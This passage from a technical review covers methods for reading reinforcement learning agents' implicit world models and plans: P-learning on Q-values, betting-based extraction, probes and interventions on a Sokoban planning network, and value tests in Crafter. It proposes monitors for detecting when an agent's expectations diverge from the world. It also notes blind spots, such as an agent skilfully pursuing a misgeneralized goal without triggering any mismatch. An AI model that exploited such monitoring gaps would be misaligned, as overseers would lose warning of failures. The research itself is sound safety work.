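| Continuous, random | Infinitely many, and only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal |

In a fully random world, each action has as many unknown probabilities as there are states, so finding them takes about as many equations. In a deterministic world, we only have to tell the states apart, and we can do that with a single number per state if no two states have the same number.

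The exceptions to "almost every" include a very common choice of reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which produces ties. The paper's remedy is to shift each state's reward by a random amount before training. In our example, even an extra 0.01 for entering the west room would separate the rooms without a second goal.

The values in a trained network are usually wrong. Letcher and colleagues show that with as many goals as states, almost any set of values still determines exactly one solution of the Bellman equation. This solution may not resemble the real world, and its entries may not even be valid probabilities. But an agent with mistaken values can still have a definite implicit world model, which we can compare with the truth.

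### The robot arm

Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm that moves in a plane. Its state consists of two joint angles, two angular velocities and the position of the fingertip, which can reach a distance of 2 from the base. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each of which was to bring the fingertip to within 0.2 of a point at distance 1 above, below, left or right of the base. The theory requires goals with this kind of reward that cover the whole state space, so the experiment is far from meeting its conditions.

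The agents used a deep version of Q-learning and learned inaccurate values, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57 against the true values. Yet the model that P-learning extracted from those values had an error of 0.00012.

Bad values can give a good model, possibly because the Bellman equation compares values with one another. The discount factor here was 0.99, so if every value were too high by the same amount c, one side of the equation would rise by c and the other by 0.99c, and 99% of the error would cancel. Errors that vary from state to state would not cancel as fully.

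The figure of 0.00012 may also make the method look better than it is. The extracted model is a neural network that predicts the next state by adding a correction to the current one. Before training, the correction is tiny, so the network predicts that almost nothing moves, which may be nearly right over one short step.

Planning is a harder test, because a model in which the arm never moves can't be used to plan a route. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model and then ran them on the real simulator. The policies were close to optimal on three goals the agent had never encountered: a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and an angular velocity of 2 for both joints. The velocity result is the most striking, since no training reward depended on velocity. The agent's values must have contained information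 about how the arm speeds up and slows down, because that affects how soon the fingertip reaches its goal.

### A car, a grid and 42 network sizes

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The model recovered from an agent trained on four position goals had an error of 0.0067, much larger than that of the arm's model, but planning inside it still worked for goals such as reaching a given speed. A second agent, trained on four velocity goals, yielded a model that differed from the first by only 0.00017. The two models' error against the true physics was about 0.0072, about 42 times the difference between them.

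Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can hold nearly the same model of the world. The same result means the two models share nearly all of their error. Both agents may have learned the same mistake, or P-learning may have introduced it, since the two extractions used the same kind of network, the same starting point and the same sampled states. This matters a great deal for detecting expectation gaps because an error introduced by the extraction isn't evidence about what the agent expects. One way to find out would be to run P-learning on exact values computed from the true physics and see whether the same error appears.

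FourRooms is a grid of 68 open cells, small enough to test the theory directly. The researchers used three versions of it:

- In the deterministic version, they subtracted a random amount between 0 and 1 from each state's reward. A single goal was then enough to recover every transition without error.
- In the windy version, the agent moves as intended half the time and otherwise veers to one side. The researchers told the solver that the next cell must be the current one or one of its four neighbours, which leaves five candidates. Four goals then gave policies within about 1% of the best return.
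- In the teleporting version, four cells send the agent to a random place in the opposite room. The theory asks for 68 goals, but 20 gave policies within about 0.1% of the best return.

In Reacher, better agents tended to have more accurate implicit models. The researchers varied the depth and width of the agent's network to get 42 sizes, and trained ten agents of each. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so sizes with higher returns almost always had lower error. Return also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well policies trained inside the extracted model did on unseen goals.

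This correlation is good evidence that the extracted models reflect something about the agents. If P-learning mainly reproduced its own starting guess, the quality of the agent would make little difference. However, all of these agents controlled the arm they had trained on, so the correlation doesn't show whether an extracted model's error would predict failure after the physics change.

### Reading dynamics from choices alone

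P-learning needs access to the agent's values, but the method in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) needs only the agent's choices. It estimates transition probabilities by offering bets to an agent that accepts multi-step goals, such as "reach this state, take this action, then return".

Suppose we want to know how likely action a is to lead from state s to state s′, which we'll call a success. We give the agent a goal that it can meet either by starting with action a and then getting at most k successes in ten attempts, or by starting with a different action b and then getting more than k. The agent's first action shows which result it is betting on.

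If the true probability is 0.7 and there are 10 attempts, the chance of more than 6 successes is 0.65, so at k = 6 a good agent begins with b. At k = 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 0.62, so the agent switches to a. The estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 70, and the estimate improves to 0.695.

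Real agents sometimes take the worse bet. Richens and colleagues therefore assume only that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten attempts takes 21 steps, because each attempt requires returning to s as well as acting. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 for this goal and at most 0.05 for a goal with 100 attempts, or 201 steps. An agent that handles long goals must therefore have learned accurate dynamics, even if it often fails. The choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes provably put no limit on the transition probabilities.

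They tested a simplified version in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. But these agents were model-based, and each planned with a learned model that the procedure had no access to. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent plans with, but not how well it would work on a model-free agent.

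The procedure also requires the agent to handle many goals. Letcher and colleagues put the number at the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For FourRooms, that is 18,496 times the depth.

A more basic obstacle to using this theorem to find expectation gaps is that Richens and colleagues explicitly aim to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the agent's subjective model. Their guarantee assumes that the agent is competent, so it is weakest for the agents with the largest gaps. An agent that is badly wrong about its world will fail at many goals, and the bound will then no longer apply.

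They describe a way around this, which is to assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound. But we have to assume from the start that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which for a model-free agent is much of what we wanted to find out.

### Checking an extracted model against the world

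Letcher and colleagues mention auditing tools as future work. The check proposed here follows from their method, but they did not test it.

An engineer extracts the model when training ends and freezes it. The engineer then scores each transition the agent makes by comparing the state the model predicted with the state that followed. If the world were random, the score would instead be how improbable the observed state was under the model. The engineer uses scores from normal runs in the training environment to set the threshold for an alarm.

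Those normal runs also help separate two kinds of gap. If the model mispredicts a transition in the training environment, either the agent learned it wrongly or the extraction failed. If the model predicts a transition correctly in the training environment but wrongly in use, the world has probably changed.

Suppose someone rebuilds the hall so that going left leads to the east room. The extracted model predicts the west room with certainty, and the first step contradicts that prediction. The temporal-difference error for the goal of reaching the street is still zero, because the two rooms have the same value. For the goal of reaching the west room, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

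An engineer could therefore detect this change from the temporal-difference errors for both goals, without extracting a model. With the extracted model, the engineer could also identify the state that the agent's values implied. An engineer who also had an up-to-date model of the building could simulate the policy in both models and see the routes diverge before the agent moves. Letcher and colleagues compared simulated and real paths of the arm from two starting positions, but only in the unchanged environment.

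The check would have the same limits as P-learning, which requires an agent that learns Q-values and observes the full state of its world. The researchers also have not tried P-learning in very large finite environments. Extraction took less than ten seconds in every experiment, though, so an engineer could repeat it each time the agent is retrained.

### When the assumed reward is wrong

P-learning also requires knowing the reward that the agent's values reflect. If the researcher assumes the wrong reward, the method wrongly attributes the resulting difference in values to the dynamics.

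Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room, either of which ends the episode, and the researcher assumes that the reward is 1 for red and 0 for blue. If the agent values the action at 0.7, P-learning infers that the agent expects the red room 70% of the time. But the agent would assign the same value if it implicitly predicted the blue room every time and valued arriving there at 0.7. If the agent then always enters the blue room, comparing the inferred prediction with the observed transitions shows a large expectation gap, even though the agent's implicit prediction was right.

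The algebra shows where the error goes. Let R be the table of assumed rewards, R* the rewards that the values actually reflect, and P the agent's real implicit predictions. If M has an inverse, P-learning returns

P̂ = P + M⁻¹ ( R* − R ) P

The second term consists entirely of reward error, but in the result it looks like a belief about transitions. Recovering the dynamics this way requires the reward, which is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, where the dynamics are required to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour.

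This is often a minor worry in situations the agent trained on, because the engineer usually wrote the reward function and training pushed the values towards it. The danger is greater in unfamiliar situations, where nothing corrected the values. If the agent's goal has misgeneralized, P-learning may make the wrong goal look like a false belief about physics.

Using more goals than states gives a partial test of the assumed reward, because a wrong reward will then usually leave a mismatch that no transitions can remove. Inaccurate values can also leave such a mismatch. If there are only as many goals as states, almost any values fit some set of transitions perfectly, so a wrong reward leaves no mismatch. Another option is to extract one model from half of the goals and a second from the rest. The physics should be the same in both, so a disagreement would suggest that the assumed reward is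 wrong for some of the goals, or that the agent learned their values badly.

The betting procedure has a similar problem, because it relies on the agent trying to win the bet. If an agent always began with action a out of habit, the procedure would put the agent's probability for the transition at about zero. Richens and colleagues exclude such agents by assuming competence, and an engineer can test that assumption by letting the agent play out the bets and counting how often it wins.

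## Reading and simulating the plans of a Sokoban agent

P-learning infers an agent's predictions from its values. If the agent's network chooses several moves in advance, a researcher may be able to read these upcoming moves from its activations, the numbers it computes while choosing an action. The researcher can also run the agent forward in a learned model, without looking inside the network. Researchers have tried both methods on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

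In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. One careless push can therefore lose the game long before the mistake is apparent.

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, plays this game very well without a model of it. It is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move, and each update, called a tick, mixes in information from neighbouring squares. Guez and colleagues noticed that the agent solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first. That looks like planning, though good rules of thumb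 might produce the same behaviour.

### Two questions about every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained a DRC agent on 250 million transitions, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They then asked whether its memory holds the answers to two questions about each square:

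- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
- Will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct one depends on what the agent will do, so it can't be determined from the board alone. Bush and colleagues therefore let each episode finish and then labelled the earlier boards with what happened next.

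To read the answers from the memory, they used linear probes. For one square in one layer, the probe takes the 32 stored numbers, g, and computes a score for each answer k:

score(k) = wₖ · g

Training sets the weights wₖ, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. Such a probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. If it predicts the agent's future well, the network must already have computed most of what the prediction requires.

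Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1 because most squares have the answer "never", which would make plain accuracy misleadingly high. For each of the five answers, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the five scores. If the agent will push boxes off 10 of the 64 squares, a probe that always answers "never" has an accuracy of 84% but a macro F1 of 0.18. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of the square.

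| What the probe reads | Agent's direction (macro F1) | Box's direction (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Memory, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The baseline is weak because its input is a single square, while the memory at that square already includes information from the rest of the board. With a three-by-three patch as input, the baseline rises to 0.46 for the agent and 0.52 for boxes. With the same patch size, the probes on the memory improve much less, to about 0.89 and 0.94, so the network seems to store the information about each square at that square.

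Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores the timing of its planned actions. They trained probes on a whole layer of the memory to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes had 64 times as many weights but beat their baseline only slightly. The memory seems to hold routes but not their timing, so a monitor could read where a box is meant to go but not directly when.

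### How the plan forms

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths grow from tick to tick. Some parts extend forward from a box and others backward from a target until they meet, and several paths can grow at once.

The agent also drops bad plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. These are hand-built levels, chosen because the plans are easy to see, so they show that the agent can revise a bad plan but not how often it does.

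The evidence from thinking time covers many more episodes. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans matched its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. They also built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This would be expected if the plan has to grow back from the far end before the agent can recognise that its first push is a mistake.

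### Why a probe needs a causal test

A probe can predict an agent's behaviour without detecting what the agent expects. Suppose some activation tracks whether a box is beside a wall, and boxes beside walls usually move along them. A probe could use that activation to predict the box's direction even if the network never used it to choose a move. The probe's output would then not be the agent's expectation, and a mismatch between that output and what happened would be little evidence about the agent.

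The remedy is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour follows. Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the memory at chosen squares:

g → g + wₖ

The intervention raises the score for answer k. The experiment used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without the intervention, the agent takes the short route. The intervention marked the squares on the short route as "never" and marked the first square of the long route with the direction that follows it. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

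| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights did surprisingly well, perhaps because each level has only two routes, so anything that disturbs the short one favours the long one. But the probe weights did much better in every case. In another set of levels, which the agent fails unless it gets time to think, adding the right arrows to its memory often let it succeed without thinking time.

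Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, set a harder test. They used standard difficult levels instead of hand-built ones, and their intervention made the smallest change that lifts a score to a chosen level α:

h → h + (p / |p|²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the memory and p is the probe's weights for the desired direction. The box probe had an F1 of 86.4%, and changing its output changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came from pushes that would have left a box stuck, which the agent did not make. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The probe for the agent's own direction also predicted fairly well, with an F1 of 72.3%, but its interventions worked only 7.1% of the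 time, or 20.7% by the looser criterion.

That seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who steered the agent's path more reliably than the boxes. But their intervention also closed off the short path, and without that part, its success rate fell sharply for agent paths and much less sharply for box routes. Their levels also put open floor between the agent and the boxes. In ordinary play, the agent walks mostly to push boxes, so its path may follow from its plan for them.

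*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same network, supports this reading. Instead of using probes, the researchers inspected the memory's channels one by one. A channel is one of the 32 numbers, followed across the whole board. They found channels that are active where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Changing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The paper notes that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

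They conclude that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This criticism is fair for the agent's movements but too harsh for the boxes, where the channels scored 86.3% and the probe 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer's plan most affects the agent's behavior. In a nine-layer version of the DRC, Bush and colleagues could read box plans slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but changing layer 6 steered the boxes far more often. An engineer who chose the layer with the best F1 would have been monitoring a copy of the plan that had less influence on where the boxes went.

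### Predicting the next five moves

Before these probes appeared, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the two ways of predicting what an agent will do. They trained four kinds of Sokoban agent on 25 million transitions each, then trained a separate predictor network for each agent on up to 50,000 transitions of its play.

The predictor had to name the agent's next five actions, with credit only if all five were right. In a separate task, it had to predict whether the agent would stand on a particular tile within five steps. This was an ordinary floor tile that the researchers had chosen at random and painted blue. In the baseline, the predictor received only the current board and action. It then also received the agent's inner state, meaning some of the computation behind the current move.

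| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor | Help with actions | Help with blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned model with a fixed procedure | The simulated path it visited most | Large | Large |
| Thinker | Learns how to search a learned model | All its simulated paths | Large | Large |
| DRC | No model, but behaves as if it plans | Its memory at every tick | Moderate | None |
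| IMPALA | No model and no sign of planning | One late layer of its network | Moderate | None |

For MuZero, access to the plan raised the share of fully correct five-action predictions from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The gain is unsurprising, since MuZero's plan is an explicit list of moves that it mostly follows. Any plan the DRC has is spread over its memory, and the predictor had to learn to find it there.

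Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the DRC's memory helped because it held a plan or only because it described the board in a more convenient form. The second explanation was plausible because IMPALA's inner state also gave a moderate gain, and there was no sign that IMPALA plans. Bush and colleagues later settled the question for the DRC, using probes and interventions to show that it does plan.

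The other method, simulation, used a world model that the researchers trained alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent. The model takes the current board and an action and predicts the next board. The agent's policy then picks an action on the predicted board, the model predicts the board after that, and so on for five steps. The predictor received this rollout instead of the inner state. This predictor did very well on both tasks, even better than the predictors given the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was an almost perfect copy of the game.

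### Why the inner state missed the blue tile

The blue tile had no effect on reward. An agent that learns only from reward has no reason to keep track of such a tile, and Chung and colleagues think the DRC and IMPALA agents probably left it out of their inner states. A further test fits this. When the predictor saw earlier layers of IMPALA's network as well, it did slightly better, probably because those layers still contained the tile's colour. (Researchers have asked the same about the coin in CoinRun, which an agent may reach without representing it.)

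This can't be the whole explanation for the DRC. The predictor's input also included the board, which showed where the blue tile was, so the only thing it needed from the memory was the agent's route. Bush and colleagues could read from a single square of the memory whether the agent would step there. Chung and colleagues' predictor compressed the board and the memory separately before combining them, which may have lost the link between a tile and the plan stored at its position. Their agent had also trained for only a tenth as long.

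The rollouts did not have this problem, because the researchers trained the world model to reproduce the whole picture and not just the parts that affect reward. This gives simulation an advantage when an agent's reward leaves out something people care about, since the agent's own activations may not reveal it.

### What happens when the model is poor

An almost perfect model is easy to get for Sokoban and hard to get for traffic. Chung and colleagues therefore made the model's job harder in three ways, and inspected the rollouts for five upward moves in a row:

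- They made the model much smaller. In its rollout, the agent pushed a box through a wall and the blue tile vanished.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, at random. The model could predict only one outcome per action, and the agent gradually faded from the picture.
- They displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. The agent disappeared from the predicted boards altogether.

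Errors like these compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five steps of a five-step rollout right 77% of the time, and all fifty steps of a fifty-step rollout right only 8% of the time. Real rollouts can do worse, because the policy acts on the model's mistakes. Once a box has passed through a wall in the simulation, the agent faces a board that never appeared in training, and its next move may be very different from what it would do in the game.

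Action prediction generally suffered less when the predictor used the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when it used simulations of the other two agents. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently more robust. MuZero can make a usable plan with a model that gets rewards and values right but the picture wrong. A plan made with a bad model can thus predict the agent's moves well even if it predicts their results badly. Such a plan is more useful for detecting expectation gaps than an accurate rollout, because the agent acts on the plan's mistakes.

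### Comparing a plan with what follows

Both teams' methods could be used to build a monitor, though neither team built one. Suppose the decoded arrows send a box right from square 1 to square 2, then up from square 2 onto a target. This plan contains an implicit prediction that, under the game's rules, a push to the right moves the box exactly one square. An engineer can save the arrows, let the agent play, and look for the first point where the box leaves the planned route. The box might leave it for three reasons.

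**The world has changed.** The agent pushes right, as planned, but the floor is now slippery and the box slides to square 3 instead of stopping where the agent expected. In a game without chance, one such push is enough to show that the rules differ from those the plan relied on.

**The agent has changed its plan.** The rules are correct, and the box goes up from square 1 because the agent pushed it up. If the engineer decodes the plan again just before the push and the arrow on square 1 now points up, the agent revised its plan. This is common early in a level. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probe data because the plan was still forming. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain thinking time. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of such a circle, compared with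 68% at matched times elsewhere.

**The probe or the model is inaccurate.** If the arrow on square 1 still points right when the agent pushes up, the probe has probably misread the memory. The engineer can count how often this happens in ordinary levels. A rollout needs a similar check because its rules come from a separate model, not from the agent.

A single event can combine these causes. Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route mid-episode. In all five published examples, the agent found another route over the next few steps. A monitor that kept the original arrows would report a mismatch, even though the agent had corrected its plan by the time it pushed the box.

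They also tried removing a wall to open a shortcut. The agent switched to the shortcut in three of five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. In those two, the saved plan would match the later trajectory perfectly, even though the world had changed and the agent was missing a better route. All of these changes were visible on the board. Changing a hidden rule, such as how far a box slides, would better test expectation gaps, because the agent couldn't see the change and replan before its first push.

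As with P-learning, an engineer with an up-to-date model of the world could make the comparison before the agent moves, by checking whether any simulated box ends up somewhere other than where the arrows lead. (Researchers have also compared the values that rollouts of different lengths give in a set of games called Procgen.) The warning could come early, since the box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But plans are least settled at the start of a level, when one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that wasn't about to do anything wrong.

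An agent that pursued a wrong goal skilfully would produce no mismatch. If it had learned to push boxes to the wrong squares, for example, it would plan to do so and then do it. A person who read the arrows might notice the wrong destination before the first push, but only if they knew where the boxes should go.

### Planning in other model-free agents

The strongest later evidence comes from the weights of the DRC. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold the plan. Wiping what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

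They also found that the plan grows through small patterns of weights that copy a "push right" activation to the next square on the right. Similar patterns work backward from targets. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. The weights therefore partly encode the rule that a push moves a box one square, and this rule is a fragment of an implicit world model. If boxes began to slide two squares, these weights would presumably still extend plans by one square. The main findings held in four other networks trained from different random starts.

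The same work bears on whether the agent searches among plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares several complete plans by their value. The later analysis found a more local process, in which competing directions at a square suppress each other until the strongest wins.

The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, so the plans found in it may not appear in other networks. Bush and colleagues repeated their probes and interventions on a ResNet, a common type of network without memory, and again found box and agent plans. The box plans were clearest around layer 10 of 24 and the agent's own path around layer 16. They also report preliminary probe results for a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

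*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting less like a board game. Its recurrent agents look for food and water and avoid predators in an area of 96 by 96 squares, of which they see only a small part. A linear decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory better than chance. However, the researchers had also trained these agents to report their current position, and without that extra task the decoder did no better than chance. The extra task, rather than reward alone, therefore seems to have made the future positions decodable. Decoding them also doesn't show that the agent uses them to choose its path.

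The plans of language model agents are harder to read this far ahead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted its next move in a navigation task 66% of the time. They predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among four directions but far too rarely for a monitor to rely on.

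AI agents can now do part of this analysis themselves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents without web access a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it plans. Over three runs, the group recovered an average of 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' main findings. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%. The group was better at finding probes than at using them to steer the player, and it missed that the player's plans grow from both ends.

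## Testing what a Crafter agent's value function knows about the rules

The Sokoban agent's memory holds a plan that researchers can draw on the board. A value function gives only one number for each state, but researchers can change one thing in the state and check whether the number changes as it should under the game's rules. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent that plays the survival game Crafter.

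### Crafter and its rewards

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game that resembles a flat, simplified Minecraft. Each episode takes place on a new random map of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees a 9 by 7 section of it. The player has to find food and water, sleep and fight off monsters while gathering materials and making tools. It starts with 9 health points and loses some when a monster attacks or when its food, water or energy runs out. The episode ends when its health reaches zero.

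Crafter has 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or eating a ripe plant, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the player reaches it in an episode. The player also loses 0.1 reward for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered. Some achievements require a particular tool, such as a stone pickaxe to mine iron or an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. Naderi and colleagues trained their agent in it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method whose critic estimates V(s). The agent receives a list of the visible squares, its inventory, and its health, food, water and energy, but has no memory of earlier steps.

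The tests used a copy of the agent saved after 10 billion training steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. This agent played 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps, and collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

### Editing a state and ranking the values

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took the moment just before the agent mined its first diamond in an episode, when it was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. They made four versions of this state: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. They replaced the diamond with stone to remove it, and left everything else unchanged.

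Only the version with both lets the agent collect the diamond's reward at once, so it should have the highest value:

V(diamond, pickaxe) > the largest of the other three values

They call such a prediction an expected ordering. The success rate is the share of states in which the critic's values satisfy it.

| Test | Expected ordering | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest value with a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% |
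| Iron | Highest value with iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Plant | Ripe plant worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Inventory | Late inventory lowers the value of an early and a late state | 10,000 | 89.1% |
| Water | Visible water adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Food | A visible cow adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

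A critic that ranked the versions at random would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time.

For the water test, let Δ(h, w) be the critic's value with water in view minus its value without it, when the agent has health h and water level w. The researchers expected Δ(2, 0) to be positive and larger than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9). Δ(2, 0) exceeded Δ(2, 9) in 98.47% of states, so the critic nearly always valued visible water more when the agent was thirsty. But Δ(2, 0) exceeded Δ(9, 0) in only 85.63% of states, so most failures concern health. Some of these may not be mistakes, because saving a nearly dead agent is worth little if it has few rewards left to collect.

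Naderi and colleagues also ran the tests on copies of the agent saved earlier in training. The success rate for an achievement was noisy at first and rose as the agent began to reach that achievement in play.

### What a violated ordering can warn of

Suppose a critic assigns a higher value to an unripe plant than to a ripe one. Eating an unripe plant earns nothing, so the critic may be predicting a reward that won't come. An engineer can discover this by testing the critic on a saved state before the agent has walked to any plant, or even before deployment. The temporal-difference error would reveal the mistake only after the agent had acted on it.

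An agent can still succeed when its critic violates an ordering. The critic failed the diamond test in 153 states, and each time the agent mined the diamond on its next move, because the researchers selected only states where it did. The same is true of the 810 failures for iron and the 13 for the plant. In PPO the critic guides the actor during training but doesn't choose the actions, so a wrong value may do no harm once training has stopped. Violations would be useful as a warning of failure only if they were more common before failures than before successes, which Naderi and colleagues did not test.

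### What a correct ordering leaves open

Naderi and colleagues take the diamond result as strong evidence that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable, rather than merely linking diamonds with reward, but the ordering of the values alone can't establish this. A critic that starts from 0.2, adds 0.5 for any diamond and adds 0.1 for any iron pickaxe would also pass the test, with values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, even though it adds just as much for a diamond the agent can't mine. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe, which is how the water test works.

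The choice of states also makes the tests easier for the critic to pass. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the version it should value most is always the real state, and the others are edited. Some edits produce situations that the agent rarely or never meets in play, such as standing deep in a mine without the pickaxe it needed to get there. If the critic gave low values to unusual states, it could pass without having learned the rule. The researchers could check this by starting from real states in which the agent faces a diamond without the right pickaxe, then adding that pickaxe.

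The inventory test shows how much editing a state can change the interpretation of a result. In ordinary play, the critic's predictions start high and fall towards zero as the agent uses up the 22 rewards. The agent can't remember which achievements it has reached, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic judges progress by the inventory. They took one state from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of pairs, both states had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one.

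This is good evidence that the critic relies on the inventory, but the values it gives the edited states are probably wrong. The swap doesn't change which achievements the agent has reached. An agent that loses its tools late in the game can't earn the rewards for making them again, so its prospects get worse, but the critic's prediction goes up. An agent that receives good tools early should do better, but the prediction goes down. The swap's apparent success therefore reflects a false expectation that ordinary play would rarely expose. It could matter after a distribution shift, for example if monsters began to steal tools.

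The experimenter also has to know the rules and work out what they imply for future reward. A wooden pickaxe lets the agent mine stone, yet Naderi and colleagues found that the critic usually gives a state with stone a lower value if the agent has the pickaxe. They treat this as a limitation of their method, because stone is so common that the inventory effect dominates. But the critic may well be right, since an agent without a wooden pickaxe has usually not made one yet and can still earn the reward for doing so, as well as the reward for stone. If the rules change without the experimenter's knowledge, tests based on the old orderings will keep giving a reassuring result.

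Even a correct ordering doesn't determine which transitions underlie it, because different transition models can produce the same values (value equivalence). The critic may give a high value to a state with a diamond and a pickaxe without representing that the diamond will move into the inventory and leave an empty square. An edit does show that a feature affects the critic's output, which a linear probe does not.

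A state can also have a high value when one of its actions is fatal. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent in a small grid world, one step before it walked into lava. After 200,000 training steps, the value of the fatal action was −0.007, while the value of the state, which is the value of its best action, reached 0.760. The state's value was high because the agent could still have stepped away.

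### Most episodes ended in lava

Lava in Crafter kills the player at once. Of the 10,000 episodes that Naderi and colleagues recorded, 69.0% ended with the agent entering lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had already collected a diamond and 64.2% when it had not.

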